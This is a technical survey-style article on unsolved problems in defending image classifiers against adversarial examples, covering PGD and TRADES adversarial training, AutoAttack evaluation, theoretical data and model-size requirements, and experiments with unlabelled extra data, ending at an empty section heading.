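# Unsolved problems in defending machine-learning models against adversarial attacks: data, masked gradients, generalisation, training cost and unknown attacks

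## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the five open problems

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, and the model frequently gives its wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial defence means keeping a model's behaviour correct despite such inputs. Most research concerns image classifiers, partly because anyone can alter an image by an exact amount and check by eye that its content has stayed the same. The same weakness also affects speech recognition, malware detection and the language models behind chatbots.

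Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They moved every colour value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the altered one a gibbon (described in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

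Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n input values, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker moves every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The sum then rises by ε × m × n. For a fixed ε, this change grows with n, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of values. Random noise of the same size does little, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train, and that this is enough to make them vulnerable in the same way.

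### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacks it is meant to withstand. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) defines a threat model by what the attacker knows about the model, what the attacker wants and how the attack proceeds. It also distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, from evasion, in which the attacker gives a trained model altered inputs such as adversarial examples.

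For images the threat model nearly always includes a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Write δ for the change, with one entry δᵢ for each colour value. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- The largest change per value, written ℓ∞, is max |δᵢ|. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the picture, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
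- The Euclidean length, written ℓ2, is √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary straight-line distance. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker spend the whole allowance on one value or spread it thinly over all of them.

Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, the most the per-value budget allows, produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the Euclidean budget but is about sixteen times the per-value limit.

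The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and often computes the changes on a substitute model, hoping they will also work on the target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the difference on one defended CIFAR-10 classifier. It correctly classified 50.0% of test images when they ran a seven-step attack on the classifier itself, 64.2% when they computed the changes on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had only ordinary training. Defenders still usually assume white-box access, because attackers can steal a model or build a good substitute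 by querying it.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train the model on attacked inputs, generated afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution from which such pairs come. 𝒮 is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and δ is one of them. The loss L is a number that is large when the model's answer is bad, θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and 𝔼 means the average over the data. The inner part of the formula is an attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for each input. The outer part is training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

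Nobody can solve the inner half exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its designers built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest successful change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps:

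$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,\, x^{t},\, y))\big)$$

In this update, xᵗ is the altered input after t steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL is how fast the loss changes with each input value, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus one. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point if the step overshoots.

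A made-up example with two input values shows one step of the attack. The original input is (0.50, 0.20), the budget is 0.03 per value and the step size is 0.02. The model's score is 3 times the first value, minus 4 times the second, minus 0.55, and it outputs "yes" when the score is positive. The correct output is "yes", and the original input scores 0.15. The attack has already reached (0.48, 0.21), where the score is 0.05 and the output is still "yes". With the usual logistic loss, the gradient there is about (−1.46, +1.95), so the signs are (−1, +1) and the step leads to (0.46, 0.23). The first value may not go below 0.47, so the projection returns (0.47, 0.23). The score is now −0.06 and the output is "no". The sizes 1.46 and 1.95 did not affect the step, because an ℓ∞ budget lets both values move equally far. A Euclidean attack would keep the gradient's proportions and step along (−0.6,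 +0.8).

In training, Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps of size 2/255 on every image from a random starting point, within a budget of 8/255, and then updated the parameters on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that updating at the worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but the loss fell steadily in the team's runs. The network also had to be big, because small ones trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

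Robustness has a price in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts: inputs the model gets wrong anyway, and inputs it gets right but which lie so near a decision boundary that a permitted change tips them over. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

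$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x),\, f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. The left term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The right term penalises any difference between the answers before and after the attack, which implementations commonly measure as a KL divergence, a standard gap between two sets of probabilities, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lifted accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

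Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary ones. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match in architecture, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average gap was 7.9 percentage points.

### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Ideally, an image would count as a success only if no permitted change fools the model. Checking every change by brute force is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 17 whole-number settings each within 8/255, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact computation is also intractable in theory, even for networks with a single layer.

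The published accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness. Each altered image that fools the classifier proves a failure, but the attack may have missed others, so a better search can only lower the score. The same classifier, from Mądry and colleagues, scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Certificates, which prove that no change within a stated bound alters the output on a given input, give a lower bound. The true value lies between the two bounds, and the gap can be wide.

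Weak testing was so common that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled a fixed test with nothing for the user to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
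- The same search with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of a rival and divides by the spread among the scores. A model therefore cannot hide behind very large or very small scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations per run. Croce and Hein tested the set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They offered it as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

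RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It records each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy at a fixed budget, architecture, publication venue and any use of extra training data. If another attack has reduced the model's robust accuracy further, it also records the lower figure. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. Croce and colleagues excluded models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks tend to fail on these whether or not they are robust. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. The best CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under the 8/255 budget.

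Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. One model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack thirty times. They added a warning for cases where the black-box attack breaks noticeably more images than the gradient-based attacks had, since gradient-based attacks have more information and should do at least as well. Further evaluation requires an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

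### The five problems

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) list five remaining challenges: dependence on data, gradient masking, generalisation, training cost and resistance to unknown attacks. They use two of these terms more narrowly than the rest of the literature, where the terms refer to harder problems. They use "data dependence" chiefly to mean that detectors of adversarial inputs rely on examples of such inputs, and "generalisation" to mean moving a defence to another network or dataset.

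Robust training appears to need far more data than ordinary training. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a region around each training image, not only at the image itself, and regions that belong to different classes can lie close together. Croce and colleagues found that extra data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. Researchers do not yet know how much data would be enough, or whether unlabelled or generated images can replace labelled photographs. The right-hand term of TRADES contains no label, which is one reason to hope that they can.

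Some defences block only the attack that their inventors used to test them. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. It can arise by design or by accident, for instance when a model's scores grow so large that its gradients round to zero. Wang and colleagues stress that masking does not move the decision boundaries, so an attack that doesn't use gradients can still find the errors. This is a problem in practice because a masked model can get the same result in a robustness test as a robust one.

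Robustness to one attack often fails to carry over to another. One likely reason is that the two budgets allow different changes. A model can be safe against every small shift of all 3,072 values and still be vulnerable to a large change in a few of them. The same attack can also succeed when given a larger budget. When Mądry and colleagues tested their network for handwritten digits, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded the one used in training. Rotations, colour shifts and printed stickers fall outside both budgets.

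Adversarial training takes much more computation than standard training. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven steps and one parameter update take about eight times as much computation as the update alone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training is usually more than ten times slower. Robust training also seems to require larger networks, which multiply the computation further.

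The last problem is that nobody can test a model against an attack that has not been invented. Robust accuracy is always measured against particular attacks and a particular set of permitted changes, and an attacker can use others. Poor generalisation between known attacks is a separate problem, which researchers can measure by leaving one attack out of training and testing the model on it afterwards. This test also gives some indication of how the model will handle future attacks, which is more reliable the more those attacks resemble the one left out.

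Addressing one of these problems can make another worse. Training against a stronger attack is the obvious way to make robustness more reliable, but it takes more steps and therefore more computation. Training against a single-step attack reduces the computation but can lead to gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of examples those attacks produce and had no robustness against PGD. *Adversarial Examples* reports that one-step training can look stronger against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, which is a telltale sign of masking. More data improves accuracy but multiplies the computation needed for each round of training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one round of seven-step training needs about 400,000 forward-and-backward passes. With a million generated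 images added, the same round needs 8.4 million. Training on a wider range of attacks to improve generalisation also increases the computation.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have used six kinds of evidence to study these problems, and none bears on all of them. The final row concerns language models, where the attacks are jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, to redirect what it does).

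| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | How much data or model size does robustness require, under stated assumptions? | Whether real images or text meet the assumptions |
| Training experiments | How far do more data, more compute or cheaper methods move robust accuracy? | Whether a stronger attack would erase the gain |
| Repeated attacks on published defences | Does a reported score hold when outsiders design attacks against that defence? | Whether a survivor would withstand the next attempt |
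| Tests on attacks left out of training | Does robustness carry over to a kind of attack the defence never met? | Attacks that resemble none of those in the test |
| Certificates | Can any change within this bound alter this output? | Changes outside the bound |
| Adaptive attackers against language-model defences | Do jailbreaks and prompt injections still succeed once the attacker adjusts to the defence? | How much a more patient or better-funded attacker would add |

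## Proofs about how much data and model size robustness requires

An adversarially trained network can do far better on its training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was almost perfectly accurate on attacked training images but only 47% accurate on attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. The team suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robust accuracy. Nobody can prove this for photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution they come from, so the researchers studied two artificial distributions simple enough for a proof.

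### Two classes around opposite means

In the first, the Gaussian model, each input is a list of d numbers. One class has an unknown mean θ and the other has the opposite mean, −θ. A fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1, and random noise then blurs every number:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here z is a list of independent standard normal values and σ is the noise level. The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The attacker may change each input number by up to ε. This is an ℓ∞ budget, but ε is measured relative to the size of the class signal, so it can't be compared directly with 8/255.

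Schmidt and colleagues proved three theorems about this model, in which c, C and C′ are constants that do not depend on d:

- If σ is at most c·d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough to learn, with high probability, a linear classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%.
- Under the same kind of condition, C·ε²·√d labelled examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough for robustness too.
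- If σ equals c·d^(1/4) and θ is itself random, then with fewer than C′·ε²·√d / log d examples every learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). Always giving the same answer would do about as well.

The noise may grow with the dimension, which keeps the ordinary problem about equally hard while the robust one gets harder.

The classifier in the first two theorems flips the sign of every example from the second class, averages all the examples into a list of weights w, and answers with the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Small errors in w matter much more under attack, as a made-up case shows. In this case, an image has 3,072 values, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 4.8, and the classifier learns from a single example.

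1. Each weight is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus an error with a typical size of 4.8. Most of w is therefore noise.
2. On a clean image from the first class, the correct parts of the weights contribute 1 each, or about 3,072 in total. The errors multiply values unrelated to them, so positive and negative products mostly cancel. What remains is a random spread of about 1,300, and the score falls below zero roughly 1% of the time.
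3. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, which here lowers the score by ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Large errors in the weights add to this sum whether they are positive or negative. The average |wᵢ| is about 3.9, while the true mean would give 1.
4. With ε at 0.25, the attack removes about 3,000 of the 3,072 points, and the classifier does little better than a coin toss. Against a classifier that used the true mean as its weights, the same attack would remove only 768 points and almost never succeed.

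Averaging n examples divides the errors by √n. With five examples, the attack removes about 1,460 points, the random spread falls to about 630, and the robust error drops below 1%.

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, √d is about 55, but the extra data that robustness requires also depends on ε² and a constant. With ε = 0.25, ε²√d is only about 3.5. The theorem is more useful for comparing image sizes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of examples needed would grow about sevenfold.

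The third theorem is the strongest, because it applies to every learning method, including neural networks with unlimited computation. It follows from a more exact bound:

$$\text{robust error} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pr\!\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon\Big]$$

where the vᵢ are d independent standard normal values. After a few noisy examples, the best guess for θ is close to zero in every entry. If every entry of the guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole guess from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. One fixed shift per class does this whatever classifier the defender has trained, which offers a simple explanation of why attacks computed on a substitute model often work on the target.

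However, this bound rules nothing out at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, because the probability in the formula is practically zero in the made-up case above. For inputs with a million values, and noise again set so that one example gives an ordinary error of about 1%, the bound shows that no method can get the expected robust error below about 40% from that one example. The proof therefore establishes a gap in high dimensions, but it does not show that 50,000 small photographs are too few for robust learning.

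Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that robust accuracy requires more data than ordinary accuracy. They trained models on growing subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, and ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022), Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the gap in data requirements from the ℓ∞ budget to other measures of the attacker's change.

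### How the right architecture can remove the gap

In the second distribution, the Bernoulli model, every value is +1 or −1. The first class has a pattern of these values, and the second class has the opposite pattern. Each value in an example agrees with its class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). With d = 3,072 values and a constant of 1, this probability is at least about 63%. One labelled example is again enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%.

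Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers need on the order of ε²d / log d examples for robustness when ε is below 3τ, and that no linear classifier can get a small robust error when ε is above 3τ. The budgets ε considered here shrink as d grows, so the number of examples grows roughly with √d, as in the Gaussian bound, even though the formula is nearly linear in d for a fixed ε.

A single nonlinear step solves the problem. The classifier first rounds every value to +1 or −1 by its sign, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. No such step exists for the Gaussian model, because its original values are not limited to a known set that the classifier could round to.

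An architecture can therefore reduce the need for training examples if it builds in a correct fact about the data. Schmidt's team tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the network came close to the best published robustness with no other change. The original network could have learned the same layer, so the gain did not come from extra capacity. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

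### Why the extra examples may not need labels

The stability term in TRADES needs no labels, and in 2019 two teams proved that the extra examples in the Gaussian model don't need them either. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In self-training, an ordinary classifier learns from a few labelled examples and predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and a second classifier then learns from the examples with predicted labels.

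Wrong guesses do little harm. If two-thirds of the guesses are right, they contribute ⅔ of θ to the average and the wrong ones subtract ⅓, which leaves ⅓ of θ. The estimate w is then too short but points in the right direction, and its length doesn't affect the sign of the score. The noise still averages out, although a signal one-third as long needs about nine times as many examples to reach the same precision.

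In the theorem, n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one-third. Training on labels alone reaches a robust error of 0.1% with 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many labelled examples. Self-training reaches the same robust error with only n₀ labelled examples, plus 288ε²√(d/n₀) times n₀ unlabelled ones. Under the constants in these proofs, self-training therefore needs 72 times as many unlabelled examples as training on labels alone needs labelled ones, but that factor stays fixed as the dimension d grows.

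Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) showed in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, just one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1%. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) contains a similar result for a Gaussian mixture.

These proofs assume that the unlabelled examples come from the same two classes as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues also analysed the case where only a fraction α of them do and the rest are pure noise. Self-training then needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled examples in total, or a hundred times as many if one image in ten is relevant. They proved that this growth is unavoidable for self-training, at least for some values of θ.

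Robustness is also easier to learn in the Gaussian model than for photographs. In the regime the proofs use, bringing w closer to the direction of θ reduces both standard and robust error, so a sufficiently accurate classifier is also robust. Real networks can be accurate without being robust. When Carmon's team used ordinary self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, their network reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. To make it robust, they had to combine the guessed labels with adversarial training.

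### Smoothness and the number of parameters

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the Euclidean length of the change in its input. A small L means that no short change to the input can move the output far. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d, they proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

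$$L \;\gtrsim\; \kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where κ is how far the training error falls below the noise level. The law has three conditions:

- The labels contain noise that no function of the input could predict, and the model fits them so closely that it has memorised some of that noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy it, and mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
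- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small L is nearly constant, so it can equal +1 on many inputs or −1 on many inputs, but not both. At least one of the two values therefore has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). A function that fits n random labels must take this rare value many times, which has a probability of about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if eᵖ times that probability is at least about 1, so p must be at least about nd/L².

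CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, about 50,000 parameters would be enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly would take about 154 million. With 10 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant L could not be much below 4.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters can be enough. Their construction places a smooth bump at each training example, with the height of its label. The resulting function has a small L but returns zero on nearly every new input, so a small L guarantees little. The law concerns the fit to the training data and the smoothness of the function, not robust accuracy on new images. It also does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid the law's size requirement unless the large network is exponentially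 large.

The figure of 154 million assumes that all 3,072 values vary freely, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and most combinations of values look like static. The estimate should instead use the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. If it were 100 for CIFAR-10, the estimate would fall to 5 million parameters. A set of images that covers only a small region raises the estimate. For example, a sphere of radius ½ behaves as if it had four times its actual dimension.

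Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called highly speculative. Multiplying MNIST's 60,000 training images by the 784 pixels in each gives a prediction of 47 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Replacing 784 with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 would lower the prediction to between 1 and 10 million, much closer to the experimental results.

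They also estimated that robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. That estimate assumes that the images' effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in an image. They cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, though they doubt that it fits their setting. With a dimension of 40 and 14 million images, the law would require only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. Until someone measures the right dimension, the law can't be used to determine whether the networks were too small.

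### Newer theory and its reach

Theorists have since relaxed several of the law's conditions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU. For inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian, L must be at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of neurons. Smooth fitting therefore takes about one neuron per training example. The limit cannot be dropped for deeper networks in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

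*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to distributions with heavier tails, mixtures of unequal components, models with several outputs and certain sequences of dependent examples. For mixtures, the new bound depends on an average over the components instead of the worst component, which makes it stronger when the components differ.

Peter's version also has explicit constants, but they are too weak to give a usable parameter count. The lower bound on L includes a factor of 1/512, so for 50,000 examples with 3,072 values each, and with every other quantity set as favourably as possible, the bound rises above 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so better ones may exist. For now, the figure of 154 million parameters is an extrapolation from the form of the law, and the theorem does not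 prove it.

The factor d also depends heavily on isoperimetry. Peter recounts that Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a weaker law, of order √(n/p), for inputs in any bounded region. Under that law alone, the CIFAR-10 estimate falls from 154 million parameters to 50,000. For classification, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier from a finite set fits all n examples, its average distance is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set.

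The size given by each of these laws is necessary for robustness but not always sufficient, because some models remain fragile at any size. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network. In their setting, and by their measure of sensitivity, these models never become robust, however many parameters they have. Another type of model in the same study met the law once p reached about nd.

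Researchers do not yet know whether photographs are easier or harder than these artificial distributions. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on training data and robustness in *It Is All About Data* and found that most of the formal results rest on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Schmidt's team suggested that real images could need less data than their lower bound if the noise is much smaller relative to the differences between classes, or if a learning method has built-in knowledge that suits photographs, as thresholding suits MNIST. But any distribution complicated enough to contain the Gaussian problem is at least as hard, and the proofs leave open whether the gap can be wider than √d.

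## Training experiments with unlabelled, generated and web-scale data

Training experiments directly investigate how much data robust training on photographs needs, which the proofs about artificial distributions do not establish. Researchers add images, retrain a network, attack it, and compare its robust accuracy with that of a network trained without the extra images. The comparison is fair only if both networks stop training at a sensible point, and the stopping point matters far more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

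### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers seldom get worse on new images as training continues, even after they have memorised the training set, so people usually train them for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can become less robust on new images as training continues. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) drops after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Robust accuracy on test images under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

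They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. The drop was largest on ImageNet, where they continued training a published robust model and its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Measuring clean accuracy alone does not reveal the problem. Carmon and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2019 and noted that clean accuracy slowly improved while robust accuracy fell.

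This finding changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. Several methods published after PGD training had reported higher robust accuracy, but most of their apparent advantage came from the choice of when to stop training. TRADES, for example, had reported 56.6%. Rice and colleagues showed that this figure depended on a copy of the network saved before overfitting set in. When they ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack.

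Using the test images to choose when to stop training can slightly inflate the reported accuracy. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 training images to make that choice. A smaller network then reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% when they used the test set, so early stopping works without access to the test images.

Other remedies worked less well than early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but also lowered its peak. Larger networks scored higher both at their peak and at the end of training, but still dropped between the two. Penalties on large parameters, cutout (which blanks out a random patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images) all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end, and barely helped when combined with it. Extra data was the one clear exception. With 500,000 additional images, the smaller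 network reached 59.8% robust accuracy at its best point. Its accuracy still fluctuated so much late in training that the average over the last few passes was only 52.9%, so early stopping remained useful.

### Self-training on half a million photographs

Carmon and colleagues had collected those 500,000 images to test self-training, the procedure from their proof, on real photographs. It took four steps:

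1. **Finding images.** They started from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of the other pictures show none of the ten classes. The team trained a classifier with eleven possible answers, the ten classes and "none of these". They discarded every picture close to a CIFAR-10 test image and kept the 50,000 per class about which the classifier was most confident.
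2. **Training a labeller.** An ordinary classifier learned from the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and reached a clean accuracy of 96.0%.
3. **Guessing labels.** The labeller assigned a class to each of the 500,000 new images.
4. **Robust training.** A new network trained on both sets with a version of TRADES. Half of each batch came from each set, so every original image appeared about ten times as often as every new one.

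The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. When the team trained a network of the same design without the extra images, it reached only 54.1% robust accuracy, even with early stopping, so the architecture does not explain the gain.

These scores come from a PGD attack with 40 steps and five random starting points, which the team tuned against their own network before AutoAttack existed. Raising the number of starting points to 20 lowered the score only to 62.3%, but a different attack might have lowered it further. A second pair of networks, which the team trained for certification, provides better evidence because certified results do not depend on the strength of an attack. With the extra training images, the team could certify that no change within 2/255 would alter the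 correct answer for 63.8% of test images, compared with 58.6% without the extra training images.

Uesato and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the same time and found that the gain depended heavily on the attack. With 200,000 Tiny Images added, their network beat a TRADES model of the same design by 5.07 percentage points under a 20-step attack. Under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, the advantage shrank to 0.77 points. Networks of this size couldn't fit the larger dataset, and their robust accuracy was low even on the training images. A 106-layer network made better use of the same data and reached 56.30% under MultiTargeted, 3.72 points above TRADES.

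More images did not always help. When Uesato's team used 500,000 images instead of 200,000, robust accuracy under MultiTargeted fell to 48.99%, below the 52.58% that TRADES reached with no extra images. They attributed the drop to images that belong to none of the ten classes. They had selected images by search keyword and by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier, which has no class for such images. Carmon's eleven-way classifier has one, which may explain why 500,000 images improved robustness in Carmon's experiment but reduced it in Uesato's, although the two teams' training settings also differed.

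Carmon and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant images by replacing a growing share of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from the same collection. The gain in robust accuracy was negligible with only random images, noticeable when half the images were relevant, and close to its full size when about 80% were relevant.

They also varied the number of images. The first 100,000 gave about half the gain of the full 500,000, which points to diminishing returns. But a run with 40,000 extra images did worse than one with none. The team suspected that their training settings did not suit so few extra images, and they warned against extrapolating from these results.

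### Wrong labels and few labels

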